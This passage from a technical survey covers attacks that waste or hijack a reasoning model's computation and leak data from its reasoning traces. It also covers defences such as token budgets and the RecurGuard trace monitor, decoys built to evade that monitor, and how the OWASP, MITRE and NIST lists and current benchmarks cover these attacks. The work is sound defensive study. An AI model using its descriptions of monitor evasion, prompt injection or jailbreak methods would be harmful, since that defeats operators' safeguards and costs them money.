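Developers could also train a model to mention a protected number as often as any other. Fairoze and colleagues think this is feasible for short numbers, but see no clear way to do it for secrets in ordinary language. The length and style of a response can also leak information. Making all responses equally long or slightly varying their wording might reduce these leaks, but the researchers didn't test either defence.

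## Limits, monitoring and other defences

Defenders can respond to overlong reasoning by limiting how many tokens a request, a user or an agent task may use, or by trying to detect and stop attacks. A limit bounds the damage even if nobody knows why the model is still reasoning, but it also cuts off honest requests that need more tokens. A detector can spare those requests but may miss some attacks.

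### Counting tokens instead of requests

Limits on the number of requests do little against attacks on a model's computation. Gu and colleagues explain that one ordinary-looking request can cause a disproportionate amount of work, so it often passes filters that count requests or measure their size. ThinkTrap, for example, crippled a private server without exceeding the usual commercial limit of about ten requests a minute.

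Suppose a service allows each account 100 requests a day, on a model that can generate up to 128,000 output tokens per request at \$50 per million. A customer who sends 100 requests and receives responses averaging 2,500 tokens uses 250,000 tokens a day, which cost \$12.50. An attacker who sends the same number of requests but runs each to the ceiling uses 12.8 million tokens, which cost \$640. A daily quota of 500,000 tokens would leave the customer unaffected and stop the attacker at \$25.

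A per-request limit bounds the computation used for a single response, provided that it covers the reasoning. Gu and colleagues distinguish caps on the work entering a computationally intensive stage from caps on the results leaving it. A maximum length for the visible answer is a cap on results, and in Cui and Zuo's experiments on DeepSeek-R1, it barely changed the number of reasoning tokens.

Token quotas for each user limit what a single account can consume, but an attacker can open more accounts. Quotas also do little about planted decoys. If a web page adds 7,000 tokens to one question from each of 10,000 customers, no customer comes near a 500,000-token quota, yet the operator pays for 70 million extra tokens. A cap on the operator's total spending would stop the loss, but anyone who exhausts the cap shuts the assistant down for everybody, which turns denial of wallet into denial of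 service. Operators who record the pages used in each request may find the cause earlier, because requests that include the poisoned page will cost noticeably more than the rest.

An agent task needs its own limit because it can set off many requests. The requests can share one allowance $B$. If request $i$ generated $G_i$ output tokens, the software lets request $j$ generate at most

$$\min\Big(b,\; B - \sum_{i<j} G_i\Big),$$

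where $b$ is the limit for any single request. The allowance should count input as well. If an agent makes ten requests, writes 2,000 tokens each time and rereads everything it has written so far, it generates 20,000 tokens but rereads 90,000. At a fifth of the output price, and without discounts for cached input, the rereading costs almost as much as the writing.

### How a limit protects other customers

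The load-share formula given earlier shows how much a limit helps a provider's other customers. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the 10% of requests that were malicious each cost about 16 times as much as a benign one and took 64% of the computing time. Halving the cost of a malicious request would reduce that share to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 8}{0.1 \times 8 + 0.9} \approx 47\%.$$

The total work also falls by about a third, which leaves room for more honest requests.

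In the same simulation, a malicious request used about 16 times as much compute as an honest one. Halving the token limit halves this ratio only if the attack traces run into the limit and the honest ones don't. ReasoningBomb's puzzles averaged 18,759 tokens under a limit of 32,768, so many traces must have ended before reaching it. A limit one eighth as high cut the ratio to 3.4, a little less than fivefold. If halving the limit also halves the compute used by honest requests, the ratio stays at 16. The provider then does less work in total, but malicious requests still take up 64% of it and honest customers lose their answers.

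### The price of a hard limit

To measure that loss, it helps to separate wrong answers from missing ones. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, treat a response as something that can end correctly, end incorrectly, or remain unfinished when the tokens run out. They borrow the method from biostatistics, where it goes by the name of competing risks. Let $h_1(t)$ be the rate at which responses that are still unfinished after $t$ tokens end correctly, and $h_2(t)$ the rate at which they end incorrectly. The probability that a response is still unfinished at a limit of $t$ tokens is

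$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t [h_1(u) + h_2(u)]\,du\right),$$

and the probability that it has already ended correctly ($k=1$) or incorrectly ($k=2$) is

$$F_k(t) = \int_0^t S(u)\,h_k(u)\,du.$$

The probabilities $F_1$, $F_2$ and $S$ always add up to one, so the responses that a limit leaves unfinished would otherwise have been in one of the other two groups.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open models on 1,387 questions from MATH, with ten responses per question and a limit of 4,096 tokens. They used the recorded responses to work out what would have happened under lower limits.

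| Token limit | Correct answers within the limit |
|---:|---:|
| 256 | 5.6% |
| 512 | 38.5% |
| 1,024 | 71.7% |
| 2,048 | 84.1% |
| 4,096 | 87.3% |

Cutting the limit from 4,096 to 2,048 tokens loses about three correct answers in every hundred responses. Halving it again to 1,024 loses twelve more, and halving it to 512 loses another 33. An operator could therefore set a fairly tight limit and lose few correct answers, but it would first need to measure response lengths in its own traffic, because the losses grow quickly once the limit reaches the length of ordinary responses.

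An operator can't use the figures to set a limit for a reasoning model, because Jiang and colleagues switched the models' thinking mode off. Average responses ranged from 532 to 1,229 tokens, while the models that Liu and colleagues tested on AIME problems averaged almost 12,000. The figures may also overstate the loss, because the method counts every interrupted response as a failure. Software that uses budget forcing could still get an answer from a partial trace.

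Models with similar accuracy can react very differently to the same limit. These are the outcomes for three of the ten models at 4,096 tokens, with accuracy among finished responses calculated from the recorded counts:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Unfinished | Accuracy among finished responses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.2% | 25.1% | 0.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 97.7% |
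| Gemma4 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 97.6% |

Qwen3.5 9B left almost one response in ten unfinished, but an operator who looked only at finished responses would consider it as good as Gemma4 31B. A higher limit might help Qwen3.5 9B, but it would do almost nothing for Qwen2.5 7B, which usually finishes but often gets the answer wrong.

There is also no obvious point at which further reasoning becomes worthless. In all ten models, the rate of correct endings rises early and then falls, and in five of them the rate of incorrect endings eventually overtakes it. Further reasoning is therefore less likely to produce a correct answer in a response that has already run for a long time than in a new one. But correct answers still accumulate at long lengths, and a length limit would take them from the users who asked the hardest questions.

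A limit that varies with the question might reduce this unfairness. Jiang and colleagues' model predicts the three probabilities from a question's text before generation starts, and they use its predictions to choose a model and a token limit together. With invented prices, this cut the average cost by 53% compared with always using Gemma4 31B, while correct answers fell from 97.3% to 96.4%. Most of the saving probably came from the choice of model, because the method usually kept the full limit. When all models had the same base price, the saving was only 6% to 12%.

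Such forecasts have an untested advantage against planted decoys. If the kettle shop sets the limit from the customer's question alone, a puzzle on a web page can't raise it. But the limit may be too low for easy-looking questions that depend on a difficult document, and an attacker who types the question directly can still raise the limit by making the question look hard.

### Structured output under a limit

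A token limit can make output unreadable to other software. If the limit cuts off a JSON object halfway through a name, the receiving program can't read any of it, including the fields the model had already filled in.

Asadulaev (2026), in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, avoids this by making the decoder plan for the limit. Constrained decoding already tracks which tokens the format allows at each point. Asadulaev's software also calculates $d(s)$, the smallest number of tokens that can complete a valid output from state $s$ of the format. With $r$ tokens left, it allows a token that leads to state $s'$ only if

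$$d(s') \le r - 1.$$

The decoder can then always close the object in time, as long as the limit permitted a valid output in the first place.

The rule raised the number of valid JSON outputs under such limits from 3 of 90 to all 90. For recursive schemas, in which an object can contain others of the same kind, the number rose from 2 to 54 out of 61. These results come from one small model on one laptop, but the guarantee for ordinary schemas follows from the rule itself, so it should hold for larger models too.

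But valid output can still be incomplete. In one example, the model had to describe a conference and its attendees. At 48 tokens, the list of attendees shrank to one person named "Dr.". At 32 tokens, the attendee list, venue and city were all empty. A broken object produces an error that the operator notices, but an empty city field may enter a database as if the source had named no city. Software that uses this rule should also report when the limit has changed the output.

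A reasoning model's trace can use up the whole token allowance before the structured part begins. The serving software would have to end the trace while at least $d(s_0)$ tokens remain, where $s_0$ is the start of the format, and preferably while enough remain for a complete answer.

### Filters on input and output

Many published attacks pass the filters that applications already use, because safety filters look for harmful content and a number puzzle isn't harmful. *RecurGuard* (Aziz and Kibria, 2026) tested a small version of Llama Guard on 50 prompts with OverThink decoys, and it flagged none of them. The output contains even less for a filter to detect if the answer is correct and doesn't mention the puzzle.

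Kumar and colleagues tested several defences against OverThink and concluded that they were largely ineffective or made the model worse at its task. The researchers designed the attack, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the Llama Guard result supports it for one common kind of filter.

They are more optimistic about detecting their competitors' attacks. They argue that a consistency check would catch Wang and colleagues' scrambled mathematics problems, and that the repeated queries ThinkTrap and ReasoningBomb send to the target would look suspicious. ThinkTrap does need repeated queries, although an attacker can run the search on another company's copy of an open model. ReasoningBomb needs no queries to the target while it learns to write puzzles, so the argument doesn't apply to it. A consistency check would also flag honest users who forget to include a number.

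### Monitoring the reasoning trace

A monitor can look for attacks in the trace instead of the prompt. RecurGuard, the monitor that Aziz and Kibria built, divides the trace into chunks of 64 words as the model writes it. A small language model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts have similar embeddings. RecurGuard then calculates three signals:

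- *Recurrence* is the share of recent chunks that closely resemble the new one.
- *Volume growth* measures whether the new chunk covers new ground, by checking how much it increases the average distance between recent chunks.
- *Task progress* compares the new chunk with the user's question and with earlier reasoning.

If $e_t$ is the embedding of chunk $t$ and $q$ that of the question, task progress is

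$$P_t = \mathrm{sim}(e_t, q) - \max_{i<t}\, \mathrm{sim}(e_t, e_i),$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity. A strongly negative value means that the model has moved away from the question and keeps returning to something it wrote before. If all three signals look abnormal for three chunks in a row, RecurGuard stops the model.

Aziz and Kibria tested it on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with two attacks, OverThink and ExtendAttack. They compared it with two simple length rules and with a monitor that flags outputs whose meaning is far from the question. The benign tasks were questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD), programming (HumanEval), school mathematics (GSM8K) and summaries of news articles. The table shows the share of responses that each method flagged.

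| Responses | Token threshold | Unusual length | Far from the question | RecurGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OverThink attacks (100) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| ExtendAttack attacks (50) | 100% | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| Honest SQuAD answers (200) | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Honest programming (100) | 69% | 80% | 1% | 1% |
| Honest mathematics (100) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honest summaries (100) | 0% | 1% | 89% | 0% |

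RecurGuard was the only method that rarely flagged any kind of honest task. It also stopped detected OverThink attacks after roughly 650 tokens, instead of the average of 8,155 they would otherwise have reached, saving about 92% of the output tokens. Its task-progress signal alone detected 99% of OverThink attacks, the same as the full method, with no false alarms on SQuAD. Either of the other signals alone caused false alarms on about 5% of honest answers.

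The comparison with the length rules is somewhat unfair because Aziz and Kibria set the length thresholds using short SQuAD answers but tuned RecurGuard on a mixture that included programming. A length rule tuned on the same mixture might have flagged far fewer legitimate programming answers and still caught most attacks, which usually ran close to the token limit.

RecurGuard raised no false alarms on 150 SQuAD questions not used for tuning, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.5%. But many of these traces may have been too short to trigger an alarm whatever they contained. RecurGuard can't raise an alarm before the fifth chunk, or 320 words, and honest SQuAD responses averaged only 357 tokens, which is probably fewer than 300 words.

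The programming tasks are a better test because their responses were much longer. RecurGuard raised one false alarm in 100 tasks, or one in 70 excluding the 30 used for tuning. None of the honest tasks was as hard as an AIME problem, on which a model may try the same approach many times before it succeeds.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be a problem if attacks are rare. Suppose that one request in a thousand is malicious and RecurGuard catches 99% of them. Among a million requests, it would block 990 attacks and 9,990 honest requests, so about ten out of eleven alarms would be false.

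### Where the monitor hasn't worked or hasn't been tried

Many operators never receive the full reasoning trace. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, which returned summaries of its reasoning, RecurGuard detected only 5 of 30 attacks. On Claude Opus 4.7, the reasoning fields were empty, so RecurGuard had nothing to analyse. Some operators can obtain summaries by changing a display setting, but the Sonnet result suggests that this wouldn't help much. Providers have the full traces of their own models and could run such a monitor, though Aziz and Kibria could not test this.

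The monitor that compares the output with the question detected all 30 attacks on Sonnet. It runs only after the model has finished, so it can't save tokens. It also flagged 89% of legitimate summaries, because a summary resembles the article rather than the short instruction to summarise it.

The tested attacks also differ from the original OverThink, which Kumar and colleagues designed so that the model would solve the puzzle and then answer correctly. In Aziz and Kibria's version, 98% of attacked responses from the small DeepSeek model used up the token limit or contained no usable answer. A model that gets stuck on a puzzle may produce a more repetitive trace than one that solves it and moves on. Sonnet answered the question in all 30 attacked runs, but the monitor had access only to summaries in those runs.

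Aziz and Kibria also designed decoys to evade their own monitor, RecurGuard. One kind increased output 11.9-fold, and RecurGuard caught it only 21% of the time, though both length rules caught more than 90% of these attacks. Another kind escaped RecurGuard every time but increased output only 2.2-fold. They see this as evidence of a trade-off, in which a decoy that completely evades RecurGuard also keeps the model on the user's question, so the model finishes sooner. The formal result behind this claim only rearranges the definition of task progress, so it can't rule out a decoy that greatly increases output and is also hard to detect. The experiments show the trade-off for one design on one model.

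Aziz and Kibria didn't test attackers who can compute how to change a text to fool the embedding model, and they didn't test the evasive decoys on any other model. Their list of future work includes complete applications that retrieve their own documents.

### Enforcing a budget or detecting the attack

Gu and colleagues argue that systems should have built-in limits on how much work they do, instead of trying to detect each attack. Most of the attacks in their survey, which covers object detectors, language models and many other systems, inflate some intermediate quantity, such as candidate objects in an image or reasoning tokens. A limit on that quantity works the same way whether the attack arrives through a prompt, a web page or poisoned training data. The argument is especially strong for reasoning models, because a token limit keeps working even if a new decoy makes an attack detector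 obsolete.

Hard honest questions can look like attacks, which is the usual objection to detection but is also a problem for budgets. ReasoningBomb's puzzles caused only 1.6 times as many tokens as AIME problems, so no threshold on length can separate the two reliably. A limit that stops the puzzles will also stop many of the mathematics problems, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that budgets can reduce usefulness and fairness. The advantage of a budget is that its effects are predictable. An operator can announce the limit in advance and sell a larger allowance to customers who need one, whereas a false alarm affects an honest customer without warning.

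The two approaches also work together. Suppose that a detector catches a share $d$ of attacks and stops each after $s$ tokens, and that every missed attack runs to the limit $L$. The average cost of an attack is then

$$d\,s + (1-d)\,L.$$

With RecurGuard's results on ordinary OverThink decoys ($d = 0.99$, $s = 650$) and a limit of 8,192 tokens, the average is about 725 tokens, and halving the limit would save only 41. If detection falls to 21%, RecurGuard's rate against an evasive decoy, the average rises to about 6,600 tokens, and halving the limit saves over 3,200. An operator with a good detector can therefore set a generous limit, but once attackers learn to avoid the detector, the limit determines the loss.

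How tight the limit should be depends on the system around the model. A reasoning trace that is too long for a live conversation can be acceptable in an overnight job. Gu and colleagues point out that the same increase in computation may be harmless in one system and cause another to fail, depending on factors such as spare capacity, queues and what the system does with a late result.

The operator also has to decide what happens when a request reaches its limit. The kettle assistant could return an error, or it could retry once without the web pages and tell the customer that it did so. The retry would use little compute and avoid any puzzle planted in the pages, but it would fail whenever the answer was only on one of them.

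## What the standard attack lists record

Before the kettle shop puts its assistant online, a security reviewer will probably check it against a published list of risks. If the list omits an attack, or describes only its general effect, the reviewer may not test for it. The main lists are the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, MITRE's ATLAS and AI 100-2 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

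### A ranking, a catalogue and a vocabulary

The OWASP Top 10 ranks the ten risks that its contributors consider most serious and suggests remedies for each. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026 and counted more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours. Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents, notes that OWASP's documents have no legal force, but auditors and large customers treat them as a baseline.

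MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a catalogue of techniques attackers use against AI systems. The July 2026 release sorts them under sixteen tactics, which are attackers' aims at a given stage, such as gaining access or stealing data. Each technique has an identifier, a description and a creation date. MITRE also gives each one a maturity level of "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", but doesn't rank them by importance. ATLAS can therefore include techniques that no criminal has yet used, whereas a list of ten has to leave most techniques out.

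NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides common terms and definitions for attacks on AI systems. It groups attacks by the attacker's goal, such as making a system unavailable or extracting private data, and treats predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, separately from generative AI. Following the document is voluntary. The 2025 edition introduced an index with an identifier for each attack. In slides about that edition, Vassilev says the index should help companies build products that check compliance. An attack without its own entry could be harder for such a product to report.

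### From Model Denial of Service to Unbounded Consumption

Since 2023, OWASP has renamed the risk closest to reasoning-budget attacks once and changed its rank twice. The table shows its rank in each edition and includes three risks that concern the output plane.

| Risk in the 2026 edition | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded Consumption | 4th, as Model Denial of Service | 10th | 6th |
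| Improper Output Handling | 2nd, as Insecure Output Handling | 5th | 10th |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6th | 2nd | 2nd |
| Hidden Context Exposure | – | 7th, as System Prompt Leakage | 8th |

The 2025 edition, dated 18 November 2024, broadened denial of service to include running costs. It also merged Model Theft, a separate risk in 2023, into the same entry. SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models* summarises the result as uncontrolled use of a model that can lead to disruption, financial loss and theft of intellectual property.

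OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* includes an unusually large input and a flood of requests among its example attacks. A reviewer who tested only those two would miss a 60-token puzzle that causes 17,000 tokens of output. Another example, resource-intensive queries, is closer to such a puzzle.

*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the security-testing software vendor Invicti, describes the 2026 entry as a shift from denial of service to cost asymmetry. It quotes OWASP as warning that attackers can cause "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves", for example through crafted prompts, stolen credentials or manipulated workflows.

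That sentence doesn't mention reasoning models, but Invicti adds in its own summary that they multiply the cost of a single crafted input, as do multimodal requests and chains of connected tools. Cyber Security News also links the entry to "extended-thinking models", another name for reasoning models. Neither account shows how much detail OWASP gives about the mechanism.

The new ranks are better established, because SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the same order as Invicti and Respan. Sixth place is higher than in the 2025 edition but lower than in 2023, when Model Denial of Service was fourth. The 2023 entry covered less, so the ranks don't refer to exactly the same risk.

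According to Invicti, OWASP now considers a limit on the number of requests insufficient and recommends spending caps, automatic cut-offs for agents, and cost controls that count tokens.

Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth, but the lower rank is not a sign that the problem has shrunk. Invicti points out that the entry now covers more, including software that automatically loads outside resources mentioned in a model's output, the channel EchoLeak used in Microsoft's Copilot.

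OWASP has extended Sensitive Information Disclosure to the reasoning trace. Respan reports that in the 2026 entry OWASP lists traces, tool-call arguments, logs, response times and token lengths as places where data can leak, and asks operators to apply the same rules to them as to the model's answer. Hidden Context Exposure covers text that an application adds to the model's input without showing it to the user, including the schemas of the application's tools.

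LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in 2025 and means Unbounded Consumption in 2026, so a test report that cites "LLM06" without the year is ambiguous.

### MITRE's entries on cost

MITRE has two older entries for attacks that exhaust a system, both created on 13 May 2021. *Denial of AI Service* covers floods of requests, but its description also mentions inputs that require large amounts of useless computation. *Cost Harvesting* covers attempts to harm a victim financially by raising the cost of its AI services, which is close to denial of wallet.

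On 30 March 2026, MITRE divided Cost Harvesting into three narrower techniques, including Excessive Queries and Resource-Intensive Queries. Excessive Queries covers large numbers of ordinary requests. Resource-Intensive Queries covers inputs that require a lot of computing power, such as "prompts that require complex reasoning", very long inputs, and requests for very long outputs. MITRE adds that a few such queries may be harder to detect and block than a large number of ordinary ones.

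MITRE mentions reasoning explicitly but briefly. It doesn't explain that a model may write thousands of hidden tokens, or that the operator pays for them. It cites OWASP's 2025 list and the original research on sponge examples, but not OverThink or ReasoningBomb. The phrase could just mean a difficult question, which would also take more work from many models that have no separate reasoning phase.

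Agentic Resource Consumption covers instructions that make an agent waste money on tool calls. The instructions can reach the agent through prompt injection or data a tool returns. MITRE's examples include needless web searches, a demand to summarise the same text a thousand times, and tasks an agent keeps delegating to itself. OTora's planted instructions, which lead an agent to open an attacker's page and then reason at length, fit this description fairly well.

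MITRE rates Cost Harvesting and its three subdivisions "feasible", its lowest level. This fits the published evidence on reasoning-budget attacks, which comes almost entirely from researchers' own tests.

### NIST's background tasks and energy attacks

NIST's generative AI section describes a planted decoy without using that term. In an attack called "time-consuming background tasks", an indirectly injected prompt instructs the model to do a lengthy task before answering the user's request. Vassilev and colleagues note that the prompt can be short. They don't mention reasoning tokens, and their example is an instruction to loop.

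"Energy-latency" is the closest match by effect for puzzles that an attacker sends directly, but the index lists it only under predictive AI. Under generative AI, the entries for attacks on availability are data poisoning, prompt injection and indirect prompt injection. A ReasoningBomb puzzle doesn't fit any of these well, because it doesn't override any instructions and the model does exactly what the user asks.

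According to the planning note in the official record for the document by Vassilev and colleagues, page x contains an error that will be corrected in a later revision. Both of these groups of entries appear on that page, and the note doesn't identify which entry is wrong. "Time-consuming background tasks" has an identifier in the text but no line of its own in the index, so readers using the index have to look under indirect prompt injection to find it.

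### Coverage of each attack

The table compares the attacks with the 2026 OWASP list, the July 2026 release of ATLAS and the March 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2. "Named" means the entry describes the particular method or channel, even if it uses another term. "Broader" means a broader category covers the attack. The OWASP column relies on Invicti's and Respan's accounts of the entries.

| Attack | OWASP | ATLAS | NIST |
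|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that cause overlong reasoning | Named: LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Named: Resource-Intensive Queries (AML.T0034.001) | Broader: Prompt Injection (NISTAML.018) |
| Decoy tasks in pages and files | Broader: LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Broader: Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) | Named: Time-consuming background tasks (NISTAML.017) |
| Extra work for agents | Named: LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Named: Agentic Resource Consumption (AML.T0034.002) | Broader: Time-consuming background tasks (NISTAML.017) |
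| Backdoors that lengthen or skip reasoning | Broader: LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Broader: Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Broader: Data Poisoning (NISTAML.013) |
| Prompts that shorten reasoning | Broader: LLM01 Prompt Injection | Broader: LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | Broader: Prompt Injection (NISTAML.018) |
| Irrelevant sentences and false hints | Broader: LLM01 Prompt Injection | Broader: Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031) | Broader: Prompt Injection (NISTAML.018) |
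| Reasoning that never becomes an answer | Broader: LLM01 Prompt Injection | Broader: LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | Broader: Availability Attacks (NISTAML.016) |
| Schemas and grammars that block a refusal | Broader: LLM01 Prompt Injection | Broader: LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) | Broader: Prompt Injection (NISTAML.018) |
| Prefilled answers and reasoning | Broader: LLM01 Prompt Injection | Broader: LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) | Broader: Prompt Injection (NISTAML.018) |
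| Altered templates or token scores in shared models | Broader: LLM04 Supply Chain | Named for templates: Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003) | Broader: Supply Chain Attacks (NISTAML.05) |
| Imitation reasoning in untrusted text | Broader: LLM01 Prompt Injection | Broader: LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | Broader: Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015) |
| Secrets in a reasoning trace | Named: LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Broader: LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) | Broader: Data Extraction (NISTAML.038) |
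| Hidden traces used to train a rival model | Broader: LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Broader: Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) | Broader: Data Extraction (NISTAML.038) |
| Encrypted traces reused by strangers | Broader: LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Broader: Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024) | Broader: Data Extraction (NISTAML.038) |
| Data sent out through images, links or tool calls | Named for images: LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Named for tool calls: AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Named: Leaking information from user interactions (NISTAML.036) |
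| Signals without a copy of the secret | Named for timing and length: LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Broader: LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) | Broader: Data Extraction (NISTAML.038) |

No cell is marked "absent", but this is weak evidence of good coverage. In Respan's summary, OWASP's prompt injection category includes any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend, which covers almost every attack on a language model. ATLAS and the NIST document are long, and may contain closer matches for some of the attacks marked "broader". OWASP's separate Top 10 for agents, announced in December 2025, may cover the attacks on agents in more detail.

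Attacks that raise costs or leak data have the most specific entries. Those that shorten reasoning, divert it or force the answer into a particular form mostly fall under prompt injection or jailbreaking, the general term for getting a model to ignore its safety rules.

The broad entries can lead a reviewer to the wrong remedy. MITRE's jailbreak entry includes "constrained output formats", but describes them as instructions telling the model to use a strict format such as JSON. In the Constrained Decoding Attack, the serving software enforces the format. A filter that reads only the prompt might therefore catch the version MITRE describes but would miss EnumAttack.

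The same entry lists affirmation, in which the attacker ends the prompt with a word of agreement. Prefill puts that agreement in the model's turn instead, which a provider can block by refusing to accept text there.

Vassilev and colleagues mention restrictions on what a model can generate as a possible defence, because they can enforce fixed safety rules, but CodeSpear uses the same kind of restriction to remove refusals. Vassilev and colleagues also suggest limiting customers' access to settings such as logit bias, which changes the scores of chosen tokens, because this can make some attacks less effective. A provider could limit access to schemas and grammars in the same way, though many honest customers need them.

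NIST's section on availability describes an injected instruction that makes a model produce a special end marker and return an empty reply. This is similar to one of the reasoning interruption attacks. A reviewer who looked only for empty replies would miss Cui and Zuo's later attack, which fills the answer with unfinished reasoning.

### How late the lists were

The lists were early if judged by the effects of attacks, but not necessarily if judged by their mechanisms. MITRE created its entries on useless computation and inflated costs almost four years before the first release of OverThink in February 2025, although it may have reworded them since. OWASP listed Model Denial of Service in 2023 and added cost in its 2025 edition, about three months before OverThink. Liu and colleagues place ReasoningBomb in that 2025 category, so OWASP had a category for the harm before anyone had built the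 attack.

Practitioners also connected the lists before they mentioned reasoning. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI systems, links its resource exhaustion category to Unbounded Consumption, Model Denial of Service and both MITRE entries. Its example is a flood of large, convoluted queries rather than a few short ones.

By mechanism, the delay was more than a year for OWASP and MITRE. These are the dates of the first entries that explicitly connect reasoning with cost:

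| List | First explicit mention | Time since OverThink's release |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 30 March 2026, Resource-Intensive Queries | 13 to 14 months |
| OWASP | 3 August 2026, Unbounded Consumption | About 18 months |
| NIST AI 100-2 | None in the index or the availability section of the March 2025 edition | – |

The ATLAS date is the day MITRE created the entry. MITRE also edited the entry on 27 May 2026. If it added the phrase about reasoning then, the delay would be 15 to 16 months. This seems unlikely, because nearly every technique in the catalogue has the same edit date, which suggests a routine update.

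NIST described planted background tasks in the previous edition of its document, published in January 2024, more than a year before OverThink. That edition explained that a web page could give a model laborious work to do before it answered, but did not mention that the work could stay in a hidden trace and leave the answer correct.

The delay varies more for the output plane. OWASP's 2026 edition lists reasoning traces as a place where data can leak, and MITRE added its entry on altered templates on 31 July 2026. Zhang and colleagues described the Constrained Decoding Attack in 2025, but in the summer of 2026 the closest entries were still general ones for jailbreaks and prompt injection.

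## Why benchmarks and attack lists lag behind

A security reviewer can also test the kettle assistant with a benchmark, a fixed set of tests with a scoring rule. A benchmark could catch an attack that the lists describe only vaguely, but the best-known ones don't measure whether an attacker can waste a model's reasoning. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compares six benchmarks with the attacks in published research.

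### Six benchmarks on a grid

Iyer and colleagues started with 932 papers from 2023 to early 2026 and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro extract every attack that works on a model in use. This excludes attacks that poison training data, including backdoors such as BadThink. Merging duplicates reduced 6,366 mentions to 2,521 attacks, and Gemini sorted most of these into categories. There are 507 categories, of which 430 are types of attack and 77 are methods for finding attacks. The researchers added 106 of the 507 from other literature or their own reasoning about possible threats, because no paper in the collection mentioned an attack that fit them.

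The table sorts the categories into four rows by the attacker's aim and six columns by the defence that the attack gets around. An attack in the "instructions" column defeats the order of priority among instructions, one in "persuasion" defeats safety training, and one in "obfuscation" disguises text to pass a filter. "Other media" covers images and sound, and "model internals" covers attacks on a model's internal state or on how it picks tokens. The table shows the number of categories in each cell and marks the cells that at least one benchmark tests.

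| Attacker's aim | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Other media | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bypass safety rules | 78 (tested) | 108 (tested) | 125 (tested) | 53 (tested) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijack tools or systems | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (tested) | 0 |
| Extract information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (tested) | 13 |
| Disrupt the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

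The three main benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, or 25%, and only four if thinly covered cells don't count. HarmBench, which uses 18 methods to elicit harmful output, covers the four tested cells in the top row, two of them thinly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents with planted instructions in 1,054 and 629 cases, cover the other two. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add no new cells. None of the six benchmarks tests anything in the bottom row or the last column.

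The agent benchmarks InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, and HarmBench covers neither cell, although Iyer and colleagues write that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common.

The 25% figure gives every cell equal weight. Weighting cells by how many categories they contain raises coverage to about 80%, because the benchmarks test the fullest cells. Iyer and colleagues reject this weighting, arguing that a cell may have few categories only because few people have studied it. Both percentages depend on how the grid is drawn, but the bottom row would have no tests even if columns were merged.

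### How reliable the audit is

An expert checked the extraction by reading 13 of the papers. All 76 attacks that Gemini had extracted were in the papers, but it had missed nine others, so it found 89.4% of the attacks. The nine were lesser-known attacks, which is a weakness in a study of neglected ones. Experts also reviewed 200 of Gemini's classifications and judged 92% of them correct.

The choice of papers is a bigger concern, because they all come from one database run by the company Promptfoo, which doesn't publish its inclusion criteria. Iyer and colleagues compared the database with the references of an independent survey of attacks on agents. It contained only eight of the 26 cited papers that fell within its scope. The techniques from the 18 missing papers still appear among the 507 categories because other papers mention them, but this doesn't show that the database represents each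 area in proportion.

A database with too many jailbreak papers makes research on everything else look scarcer than it is. This bias would weaken Iyer and colleagues' conclusion that some subjects are neglected. They argue that any bias would strengthen it, because if the database contains too many papers on popular subjects, the neglected ones must be even more neglected than they appear.

One cell also shows that the category counts are rough. Two of Iyer and colleagues' own benchmarks test attacks that extract information through indirect injection, and EchoLeak was such an attack, but the grid has no category for them, and Iyer and colleagues describe this as a gap in the literature.

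This doesn't undermine the main finding about the six benchmarks, because the researchers mapped them from their documentation. It matters more for claims about why the gap exists.

### The concentration on jailbreaks

The simplest explanation is that researchers mostly study how to bypass safety rules, which accounts for 377 of the 507 categories (74.4%) and about 84% of all mentions. Jailbreaks appear in 712 of the papers and service disruption in 49. In their 2026 survey of resource threats, Zhang and colleagues still call the area "emerging".

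However, information disclosure attacks have benchmarks despite a similarly small literature. They appear in only 55 papers, barely more than service disruption does, yet both InjecAgent and AgentDojo test for data theft.

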